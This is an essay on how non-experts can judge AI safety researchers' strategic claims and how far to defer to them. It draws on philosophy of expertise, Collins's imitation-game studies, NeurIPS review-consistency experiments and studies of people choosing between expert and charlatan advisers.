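# Judging AI researchers' strategic views from outside, and how far to defer to expertise

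## What is a strategic judgement, and who counts as an expert?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its researchers run experiments and prove theorems, but they also hold opinions on larger questions, such as how great the danger is, how soon it will come and what anyone should do about it. Officials, donors, journalists and students have to decide which of those opinions to believe, usually without being able to check them. Philosophers since Plato have studied the general problem of how a person without expertise can choose among people who claim to have it.

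In a typical case, a researcher gives a talk on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal computations. After a few questions about the method, someone asks whether any of this work will prevent a catastrophe. The researcher answers because avoiding the question would look odd, and the listeners trust that answer about as much as they trust the results on the slides.

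The slides dealt with technical questions that an experiment or a proof can settle. Does a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a network's internal activity into pieces a person can label) catch harmful requests better than a simpler classifier does? Can one model spot sabotage in a test environment by reading another's written reasoning? Do the effects of safety training last through a few hundred further steps of training on unrelated text? Do models behave better when a prompt looks like a test? Researchers often get the answers wrong, but somebody else can rerun the experiment.

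The question about catastrophe was strategic. So are these:

- How likely is it that people will lose control of AI systems?
- In what year will AI do most scientific research without human help?
- Is deliberate misuse a larger danger than systems acting on their own?
- Will companies accept slower or costlier products in exchange for safety?
- Should the next hundred safety researchers go into interpretability or into something else?

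A strategic judgement is a view on a question of this size, as opposed to a technical result.

Researchers often present technical findings and strategic judgements together. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team, sparse autoencoders have not lived up to the field's early expectations, and interpretability is probably too popular relative to other safety research. The first claim summarises experimental results. The second compares the value of whole research programmes, including Nanda's own, which no experiment will establish. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work that it can test against concrete tasks on today's models. Someone could accept every experimental result behind that move and still think it was a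 mistake.

Iskra Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?* draws the same distinction in advice about COVID-19. Epidemiologists, who recommended lockdowns in the spring of 2020, were the obvious people to ask about infection. But whether a lockdown was a good idea overall also depended on its effects on jobs and on people who live alone, and on how to weigh these against infection and each other. Epidemiologists had no special training in most of that, and Fileva finds it hard to see why they would be experts on the weighing. Anyone who deferred to them on the overall decision was relying on what she calls "partial expertise".

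The interpretability researcher is in the same position as the epidemiologist, or a somewhat worse one, since epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from. Fileva also distinguishes expert knowledge from expert opinion. When experts contradict each other, lay people cannot tell which of them, if any, knows the answer, so for practical purposes they should assume that none of them has more than an opinion. Specialists contradict each other on every question listed above.

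### Experts and people with the reputation of experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposed a definition that later writers still argue about. An expert in a domain holds many true beliefs about it, more than the great majority of people do, and has the skills to answer new questions correctly. Goldman also requires a minimum level of knowledge, because if nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, someone who avoids a few of them is still not an expert. He admits that this minimum is very vague. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. Thomas Grundmann, in a later chapter with the same main title, points out that reputation doesn't always match expertise, since there are unrecognised geniuses as well as charlatans with a following.

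The part about new questions is easy to underrate. Grundmann imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and immediately answers whatever Max asks. Max can therefore acquire more true mathematical beliefs than most people ever could, but he is obviously not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that expertise can't be defined only by true beliefs or reliable answers. He prefers to define it by the evidence a person has and their skill in reasoning from it. Fileva similarly requires that an expert be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on someone else's word. Many people in AI safety could be in a position like Max's. A person who eats lunch every day with well-known researchers can pick up a complete set of opinions on AI timelines without working out any of them, and nobody has shown that those researchers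 are as reliable on timelines as Andrew is on mathematics.

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, ties expertise to sustained and relevant inquiry rather than to truth. Even an expert often cannot say whose view matches the facts, he argues, but people can usually see who has done the work. By that standard AI strategy already has experts, since some people have thought about little else for many years. But Hardwig expects their views to be better than an amateur's only where such inquiry helps to find the answer. Grundmann's example of how this can fail is Franz Gall, the phrenologist, who read personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert on personality, and no amount of further work on skulls would have made him one. Ptolemy, by contrast, was an expert astronomer for his time, although he thought that the sun went round the earth. A large part of what an outsider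 needs to know is whether long study of AI strategy is more like Ptolemy's astronomy or more like phrenology. Goldman's stricter definition has the advantage of leaving that open, because under it effort alone does not make someone an expert.

An insider has working knowledge of a field. An outsider cannot check the field's claims from their own knowledge. Lay people are outsiders to every technical field, but specialists are also outsiders to most fields, and sometimes to parts of their own. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and the collaboration then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it needed. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result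 might require. The knowledge needed for AI strategy is spread at least as widely, across machine learning, chip supply, corporate incentives and relations between states. A person can be an insider in one of these fields and an outsider in the rest.

Deference is moving one's belief towards another person's because they hold it, not because of the reasons they give. Suppose a researcher argues in a talk that AI will be hard to control. A listener who missed the argument but raises their own estimate of the risk on learning that the researcher's is high has deferred, while one who followed the argument and found it convincing has not. Grundmann describes the extreme case, in which a lay person accepts whatever an authority judges within a domain, regardless of any other reasons they have. Smaller shifts also count, and probably make up most real deference.

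### Knowing the subject and knowing the debate

Goldman divides the questions in any field into two groups. Primary questions are the ones the field exists to answer, about what is true of its subject. Secondary questions are about the evidence and arguments that bear on the primary questions, and how prominent researchers assess them. An expert in the full sense knows a great deal about both. Suppose two people have read everything and know everyone's position, but disagree sharply on the primary questions, with one largely right and the other largely wrong. On the strict definition, the one who is wrong is not an expert. Many people would find that harsh, and Goldman allows a weak sense of "expert" that covers anyone with a thorough knowledge of the secondary questions.

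In AI safety, the weak sense of expertise is the easy one to satisfy and verify. A diligent reader can learn the main arguments for and against expecting an AI takeover, who holds which view and how each side replies to the other, and other readers can check that this person has understood it all correctly. But that doesn't show that the person's own estimate is any good. If one such reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another puts it at 90, both may explain the debate very well, but at least one of their estimates is badly wrong. Weak-sense experts can tell an outsider what people in the field think and why. Outsiders often go on to ask the same person what will happen, which is a different question.

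### Statements an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who cannot find out from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time or place and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. This was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. An onlooker who knows that a certain astronomer made the prediction long before will then have evidence about the astronomer's expertise.

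Even specialists cannot yet check a strategic claim about AI, such as when it will run its own research, whereas astronomers in 2000 could already check the eclipse calculation. Some of these claims will become exoteric, or checkable by outsiders, once the predicted date has passed. Others may never become so, because nobody can observe what a rejected plan would have achieved, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

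A statement can be esoteric because listeners don't understand it, or because they understand it but can't tell whether it is true. When lay readers see a sentence about the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder, they can tell from the vocabulary that it is outside their expertise. "AI will probably end in disaster" is easy to understand but far harder to check. Strategic claims like this can sound like common sense even when common sense is of very little use in judging them.

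### Choosing between two experts

Several philosophers hold that a listener may accept what someone tells them unless there is a reason not to. Goldman does not need to dispute this, but he observes that it stops helping when two putative experts contradict each other, since nobody can accept both. The listener then needs evidence about the speakers. The novice/two-expert problem is whether a person who remains a novice can be justified in believing one putative expert over another, and on what grounds. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the domain or does not trust them enough to judge the experts by them.

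Experts can judge another expert more easily than novices can, because they can assess the person directly, by comparing what the person says with what they already know of the subject. They can also ask colleagues whom they have already assessed in this way. Novices don't know enough to make the comparison. Goldman likens them to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether novices can check intellectual experts in a similar way, and he considers five kinds of evidence, from the experts' arguments to their past record.

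Plato was less hopeful in *Charmides*. Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what counts as knowledge, with no particular subject of its own. Socrates argues that a man who had only this could not tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. To test a doctor, he would have to ask about health and disease and find out whether the doctor's words were true and his treatments right, which requires knowing medicine. The same applies to other crafts, where only a fellow craftsman can recognise a real one. Socrates acknowledges what people lose by lacking the general skill, since with it no false doctor, pilot or general would go undetected, and a city could give every task to somebody able to do it.

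Hardwig makes a similar point but is less troubled by it. A patient may suspect that a doctor is incompetent, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Good questions expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking other doctors helps, but then the patient depends on them too. Hardwig still thinks the patient's belief can be rational, as long as the patient has good reasons to think that the doctor has good reasons. He even says that a lay person who raises an objection must let the expert dispose of it, even if it still seems sound to the lay person. In a 1991 paper he called such trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, called it blind without the qualifier.

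Goldman thinks it concedes too much to call a novice's trust in experts "blind". A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking they are better than a rival's, as a juror does on learning that one witness was out of town. Goldman claims only that this is possible, and grants that it is often hard. Hardwig admits that his advice doesn't help when the experts disagree and nobody can rank them. The lay person must then suspend belief or, if that won't do, choose an expert nonrationally.

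The listener at the interpretability talk is in roughly that position, but there may also be no expert on the strategic question at all. Hardwig's reassurance that even a lesser expert will do better than a lay person assumes that experts exist. Suspending belief does not much help a legislator with a vote next week or a student choosing a career. They need to know whether outsiders can tell whose strategic judgement is good, and how far to defer when they cannot tell.

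## How do people in a field tell who understands it?

Someone who trains language models for a living can often tell after a short conversation whether a stranger understands the work. The expert assesses the stranger directly, by comparing what the stranger says with what the expert already knows, and does not need credentials or references. A novice does not know enough to make that comparison.

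The judge starts with a question they could answer themselves. A correct reply is some evidence of understanding, but the speaker may have memorised it, so the judge then changes the case, perhaps by altering a number or removing a component. A memorised answer no longer works, and the speaker has to use an understanding of the mechanism to work out what the change does. The judge can also make a deliberate mistake in a remark of their own and see whether the speaker notices, which is harder to prepare for because the speaker does not know they are being tested.

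Suppose a speaker says in a talk that a model trained by reinforcement learning "wants reward". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A judge can tell very little from the remark alone about whether the speaker understands this process, because competent researchers use the phrase as shorthand, and so do people who think the model works for reward the way a dog works for biscuits.

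The judge might begin by asking what happens to the reward after the scoring rule produces it. The algorithm uses it to calculate the change to the weights, and in the usual set-up for language models, the model never receives the number. A speaker could have memorised that answer, so the judge then asks what would change if the engineers added five points to every reward. Nothing would change with algorithms that compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same problem, because the average would also rise by five. Someone who pictures the model as a dog being rewarded will expect it to try harder. The judge might also ask what would happen if the engineers deleted the scoring rule after training. The model would carry on as before because its weights would stay the same, whereas a dog would eventually lose interest once the rewards stopped.

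To plant an error, the judge might mention in passing that the model remembers its last score and tries to beat it. A speaker who understands training should object that the model has no such memory unless someone built one in. A speaker who agrees may be ignorant or just polite, so the test is worth repeating.

The original claim could still be true. Training might produce a model that represents its own scoring process and acts to score well, even when it isn't being scored. A speaker who points this out, and can say how that model would behave differently from one whose habits happened to score well, shows more understanding than someone who hastily withdraws the claim.

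### Relying on people already assessed

Nobody has time to question everyone in a field, so scientists also rely on the judgment of colleagues they have already questioned. Philip Kitcher described this indirect assessment in work from 1993 that Goldman summarises. For example, Ana, who trains models, has questioned Ben about training and found his answers sound. If Ben tells her that Carla's work is good, Ana has a reason to trust Carla without having met her.

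The chain starts from Ana's own knowledge of training, and it can fail in two ways. Ana may have misjudged Ben, or Ben may know a lot about training but still judge Carla poorly, especially if Carla works on chip supply. People in AI safety often recommend each other across specialties like these, and they rarely say what they were able to check.

Scientists sometimes judge work by its author's reputation without reading it. Collins (2016), a sociologist who has studied gravitational wave physics since 1972, gives an example in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, decades before most of his colleagues accepted that anyone had. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his earlier signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field what they made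 of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so far that they treated the paper as if it did not exist. An outsider could not have told this from the text. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that the software that screens submissions to a physics preprint server still let the paper through.

Collins calls this skill domain-specific discrimination, which means knowing whom to take seriously, and on what. He thinks it takes years to acquire, and it also fades. In September 2015, when physicists began emailing each other about the first confirmed detection, he saved 104 messages from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew about 20, and he estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could follow the messages but often couldn't tell how much weight to give them. He once told a scientist that he found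 an argument very weird, and the scientist agreed but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it.

Physicists cannot read everything, so ignoring Weber was probably reasonable. But if he had been right in 1996, his colleagues would have been slow to find out.

### The imitation game

Direct assessment mostly happens in conversation, and people can learn to hold a conversation about work they cannot do. Collins did this himself. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including fellow sociologists, and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He calls this fluency without the ability to contribute interactional expertise, and distinguishes it from contributory expertise, which is the ability to contribute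 to the field.

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Robert Evans revived the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest version, which has three players. The interrogator and one respondent belong to the same group. The other respondent, the pretender, doesn't belong to it but answers as if they did. The interrogator writes the questions, usually six to eight, reads both sets of answers and decides which respondent is the pretender. The organisers encourage questions that take immersion in the group's life to answer, and discourage interrogators from trying to work out who is lying.

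The score is the pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

The pass rate is 0 per cent if the judges always identify the pretender, and 100 per cent if they are right only half the time, as they would be by guessing. When blind people pretended to be sighted, with sighted people as judges, the pass rate was 86 per cent, which means about 57 right guesses in 100 if every judge made a choice. When sighted people pretended to be blind, it was 13 per cent, or about 93 right guesses in 100. Collins and colleagues explain the gap by noting that blind people have listened to sighted people talking all their lives, while sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about being blind.

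In *Walking the Talk*, Collins and Evans discuss experiments on colour blindness, perfect pitch and gravitational waves. Colour-blind people are in the same position as the blind players, since they grow up surrounded by talk about colour. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note, is rare, so most people have had little chance to learn how people who have it talk about it. If exposure to such talk is what matters, colour-blind people should pass as people who see colours, but people without perfect pitch should be easy to catch. The results fitted this prediction. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from full members, but could pick out people who lacked that socialisation.

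Collins took the physics version of the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

With a single pretender and seven questions, this might only show that the questions were too easy. Collins's repeat in 2015 is more informative, because other people sat the test as well. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff University, set eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change if its laser were ten times as powerful. This is a varied case of the kind described above: a person who has merely heard that more power helps will miss that it can make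 matters worse at low frequencies. The respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as those physicists, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and gave each one to four points, from "does not know" the physics to "knows" it. The average totals, out of 32, were:

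| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | By 2 social scientists who knew the project | By 2 other social scientists | By 2 physicists from other fields | By Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew the project | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
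| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |

The specialists marked their colleagues eight points higher than astronomers who worked nearby. The social scientists with no connection to the project gave everyone about the same mark, with Collins slightly ahead of the physicists. With two to four markers per group, differences of a point or two mean nothing, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if telling experts apart requires some of their knowledge.

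The marks from the two outside physicists, who worked on theoretical optics and particle physics, are the most relevant to AI. Both had far more scientific training than any social scientist, yet one marked almost at random. The other separated the specialists from everyone else but grouped Collins with the non-specialists, perhaps because of his style. The astronomers did little better as respondents. The best of them had learned about the subject from seminars, review committees and popular articles, but the group averaged only a little above "unconvincing". Working in a neighbouring field did not help much, and training language models may not help much with the arguments about AI risk, which surveys suggest many AI researchers barely know.

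Collins insists that passing his test is not a hoax, because a person with interactional expertise understands the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements. He adds that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often rely on similar expertise. That seems right, since he answered questions he had not seen before, which Grundmann's Max could not have done without phoning his mathematician friend. But a judge who only hears people talk cannot tell those who could run the experiment from those who have spent years around people who do. In AI safety, a well-connected journalist or grant-maker might sound just like a researcher.

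### The ideological Turing test

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version of the game for political argument, which he called the ideological Turing test. Paul Krugman, another economist, had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. To test this, Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

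Collins's game tests whether a person has absorbed what a community knows, while Caplan's tests whether they can argue for a position they reject so well that its supporters think one of them wrote the argument. That includes knowing which arguments the supporters find convincing and which they find embarrassing. In AI safety, a researcher who thinks human extinction is very unlikely could write the case for expecting it, and people who do expect it could try to pick hers out from a set of sincere ones. If they spot it at once because it relies on an argument none of them would use, her reasons for dismissing the danger may also address a view that nobody holds. If they can't pick it out, her disagreement probably doesn't come from misunderstanding them.

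An impersonation test can mislead if the judge spots a pretender by slang alone, or if the pretender passes by reciting phrases. Follow-up questions about varied cases help with both problems, so a live exchange is a better test than a written essay. People may also be right to reject a view they can't impersonate, as astronomers are right to reject astrology even though few of them could pass as astrologers.

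### When insiders judge the same work

Direct assessment is of limited use if competent judges often disagree about the same work. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has tested this twice by having two committees review the same papers independently.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence look back at the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions for review by two committees, and both committees finished reviewing 166 papers. The committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9 per cent. So each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent. The real committees did better than that, but their results were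 closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the repeat in 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for random decisions. That count includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, which are treated as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent. Once again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if another committee had made the decisions.

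Many of these papers were borderline. The organisers later showed some of the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 per cent, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 per cent did they think the other committee had been right. But the committees reached unanimous and opposite verdicts on 24 papers, so not every disagreement was about a borderline case. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or a close precedent that the other had missed.

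In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the 2021 reviews into separate claims. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6 per cent of the issues that further reviewers of the same paper would eventually raise. Only about a third of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. The researchers used a language model to check the concrete criticisms against the papers, and it classified 18.2 per cent as plainly wrong. That figure may be too high, because the check used the final versions, which authors could have fixed in response to the reviews. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to come from reviewers noticing different things rather than weighing the same things differently.

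Nobody has repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements, and estimates the disagreement from public scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The estimate is 20 to 25 per cent for each year from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. It is exploratory and probably somewhat low, since the same method gave 21.9 per cent when applied to the conditions of the 2021 experiment, where the true figure was 26.6 per cent.

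Other fields have had similar trouble. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had recently printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

Insiders may still be able to recognise competence, even though the NeurIPS committees disagreed about which papers to accept. The committees were deciding whether a paper belonged in roughly the top quarter, which depends on novelty and importance as well as soundness. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer. Reviewers would presumably agree far more often on whether the authors know how to train a model, which is an easier question. Strategic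 judgement is more like choosing the top papers, because it too is largely about what is important.

### Why judges cannot rank people above their own level

If a hundred questions about a field are ordered from easiest to hardest, a judge might know the answers to the first sixty. A speaker who knows only the first forty gets forty of those sixty right, so the judge can see where the speaker's knowledge ends. Two other speakers, who know the first seventy and the first ninety-five, both get all sixty right. The judge learns that each knows at least as much as the judge does, but not which knows more. The two may contradict each other on the remaining forty questions, where the judge has no answers to check theirs against.

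The judge will also be wrong about some of the sixty. A weaker speaker may share the mistake and get credit for it, while a better speaker gives the right answer and loses a mark. This happened to Collins when he marked the 2015 test. One question asked what a detector gains from being underground. Collins thought that the main benefit was escaping the changing pull of air moved by the wind, and that the physicists had all got it wrong. After many inquiries he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. The field had since decided that the wind mattered little and that small ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He had given himself 28 points and the physicists 23. (Justin Kruger and David Dunning's well-known experiments concern the related failure of unskilled people to see their own mistakes.)

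The NeurIPS results show a similar weakness in judging the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for the most prominent slots and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. The choices partly reflected how much a paper would interest a wide audience, so some disagreement was to be expected. Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores from 2014 with each paper's citations about seven years later. The correlation was not significant among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and weak among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers had already passed a cut based on the same scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but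 two of the accepted ones.

The ceiling is not completely rigid, because people can often follow a proof they could never have found, so a judge can recognise somewhat better answers than they could give. A strong speaker may also point out a mistake in the judge's own question, which is good evidence that the speaker knows more on that point. Both require the speaker to explain and the judge to follow the explanation. Judges also catch errors, even simple ones, only if they look for them. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Any reviewer could have caught those by looking up the references.

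### Understanding a field and being right

An imitation game would work for phrenology. Practising phrenologists could set the questions, a sociologist who had spent ten years among them could answer, and the judges could correctly conclude that the sociologist understood phrenology. A high mark means that a person's answers match the judges' beliefs. In physics, it is also evidence that the person knows something true about the world, because experiments have tested many of those beliefs. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about agreement between reviewers. If both committees had accepted the papers with the most references, they would have agreed every time and still chosen badly.

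Caplan's test can't show who is right about economics either. If two AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe can each pass as the other, their disagreement probably doesn't come from misunderstanding, but the test doesn't show which of them is right.

The speaker who said that models want reward might answer every question about reinforcement learning correctly and then predict that AI will end in disaster. A judge who trains models can see that the argument fails if it depends on models remembering their scores. But the judge can't use knowledge of training to check a prediction that depends on whether companies will slow down when a competitor does not.

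## How well do lay audiences tell experts from impostors?

Most people who pay for advice about AI or vote on AI issues can't check any of a speaker's claims about it, though someone who trains models can check at least some of them.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that money doesn't solve this problem. His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could easily have afforded the farmer's knowledge, but plenty of people claimed to have a remedy for smallpox, and he couldn't tell who was right. A buyer who can't recognize expertise can't reliably buy it at any price, and a bigger budget may just attract more sellers. A philanthropist with a billion dollars for AI safety and no way to judge research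 plans is in much the same position.

Lay people can sometimes test for an ability they lack. Suppose a colour-blind woman owns a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a man claims that he can see the difference. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she did. If he is bluffing, he will be right about half the time, and his chance of getting ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. After enough correct answers, she can be almost certain that he sees the difference, even though she still can't. The test works because she can repeat it easily and always knows the right answer. A donor can't test a forecast of an AI takeover this way, because the takeover would happen at most once.

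Wentworth's anecdotes don't show how often buyers go wrong in practice. Several experiments put numbers on it.

### The expert and the charlatan

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, in *The Expert and the Charlatan*, gave 272 students at two British universities eleven multiple-choice questions about economic policy, nearly all with four options. They counted an answer as correct if at least 70 per cent of the academic economists they surveyed had chosen it, although agreement on one question fell to 66 per cent when more economists replied.

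After answering each question, the students saw the answers of two computerised advisers, an expert and a charlatan. The expert gave the economists' answer 85 per cent of the time (70 per cent in some sessions). The charlatan always gave the answer that had been most popular with 73 Greek volunteers in a pilot study. That answer was right on six of the eleven questions (55 per cent). The students knew how accurate each adviser was, but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the whole questionnaire for them, and most earned money for each answer it got right.

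In the first experiment, only 15 per cent of the 69 students chose the expert. The others had some reason to choose the charlatan, because people who know something about economics should expect the more accurate adviser to agree with them more often. They didn't know that the charlatan agreed with them because it was giving popular answers.

In the second experiment the researchers told 203 other students exactly how the charlatan worked, using examples and a quiz to check that they had understood. They added that the popular answer had attracted 63 per cent of the volunteers on average. A student who resembles those volunteers should therefore expect to agree with the charlatan on about 63 per cent of questions. If *p* is the chance that the student's own answer is right, the expected agreement with the expert is:

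*p* × 0.85 + (1 − *p*) × 0.15 ÷ 3

The first term covers the cases where both are right. The second covers those where both are wrong and happen to pick the same one of the three wrong answers. Students in the first experiment got 47 per cent of the questions right, which gives an expected agreement with the expert of only 43 per cent. So an ordinary student should choose the adviser who agrees with them *less*. Only someone who expects to get about eight of the eleven questions right should do the opposite. (The researchers put this threshold at seven, but their formula gives eight.)

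Even with this information, only about 28 per cent chose the expert. The researchers conclude that the explanation scarcely helped, because the difference from 15 per cent was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But the first experiment had only 69 students, so the explanation may well have helped a little. The most telling result concerns 99 students who thought they had got six or fewer questions right and who agreed more often with the charlatan. By their own estimate of their ability, they should have chosen the expert, but 76 chose the charlatan.

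In the last stage, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, and the students could change adviser before the next one. By the final question, 46 per cent of the first group and 52 per cent of the second were using the expert. The researchers calculate that about 70 to 75 per cent of perfect learners would have ended up with the expert. The figure is below 100 per cent because the expert made random mistakes and the charlatan sometimes did just as well. In the runs where the expert was ahead, between 90 and 100 per cent of perfect learners would have chosen the expert, compared with about 60 per cent of the actual students. This feedback was unusually good, since the right answer appeared within seconds and nobody could dispute it.

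### A second attempt with the general public

Students might be unusual, and an expert who makes mistakes is harder to spot. In *‘Identify the Expert’*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems with an online experiment whose hypotheses and methods they had published in advance. Their 600 participants matched the population of England and Wales in age and sex. Each answered ten questions with two options. The expert was now always right, and the popular adviser was right on four of the ten. Participants knew these scores and how the popular adviser chose its answers. Picking the expert earned them £3.15, and picking the popular adviser earned them £1.05.

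The researchers told each person in one group of 200 how many questions they had got right, which was usually enough to identify the expert for certain. Suppose a woman learns that she got five right. The expert is never wrong, so she agreed with the expert on exactly five questions. If she agreed with one adviser on five questions and the other on seven, the first is the expert. Another group of 200 saw the same information about a stranger's answers, so that nobody had to side against their own opinions.

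| Participants | What they knew besides the advisers' accuracy | Chose the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Nothing more | 15% |
| 203 students | How the charlatan picked its answers | about 28% |
| 200 adults | How the popular adviser picked its answers | 32.5% |
| 200 adults | The same, plus their own score | 42% |
| 200 adults | The same, plus a stranger's answers and score | 34% |

Every group did worse than it would have by tossing a coin. People did better when they knew their score, so overconfidence explains part of this. For 46 per cent of participants, average confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Vanity seems to matter less, since people did no better when judging from a stranger's answers.

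Even the improvement from 32.5 to 42 per cent probably doesn't mean that many people worked out the puzzle. An exploratory analysis in the appendix to *‘Identify the Expert’* splits participants by which adviser they agreed with more. Learning their score made those who agreed more with the popular adviser about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the expert, but made those who agreed more with the expert about 30 points *less* likely to. A disappointing score seems to have made people distrust whichever adviser they agreed with more, even when that adviser was right.

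The American Economic Association hosts this appendix, which suggests that one of its journals has accepted the study. The same four economists ran both experiments, so an independent replication would be useful.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Participants in the second study got little more than half of the two-option questions right, about as many as they would have by guessing, and the majority was wrong on six of the ten. Agreement is a decent guide to expertise where most people are right, but a bad one on questions like these. Nobody knows which kind of question "will AI cause a catastrophe?" is. People who expect a catastrophe can say that their critics are telling the public what it wants to hear, while the critics can say that films about killer robots have skewed the public's view.

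Participants also saw only the advisers' answers, with no reasons or credentials. Someone scrolling through one-line predictions about AI is in a similar position, and will probably conclude that the sensible experts are the ones who already agreed with them. Attending a talk is less similar, because the speaker has to explain something.

### Seeing better answers and not recognising them

People who lack knowledge can also fail to notice when someone else has it. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning had students at Cornell University take a grammar test. Some weeks later they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five tests by their peers. The strong students realised that they had ranked higher than they had thought. The weak students marked less accurately and still believed they were above average.

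Critics have argued that much of the gap between people's scores and their self-assessments is a statistical artefact. This objection is weaker against the marking exercise, but fewer than 40 students took part in it. Later work by Dunning and Jeremy Cone found that people are better at identifying the least knowledgeable members of a group than the most knowledgeable. This fits the earlier point that judges can't rank people who know more than they do.

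Chess players are not lay people, but they can show the same reluctance to learn. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games, then showed them another player's evaluation and let them revise their own. The advice failed to narrow the gap between weak and strong players, partly because the weaker players lost more by sticking to their first opinion.

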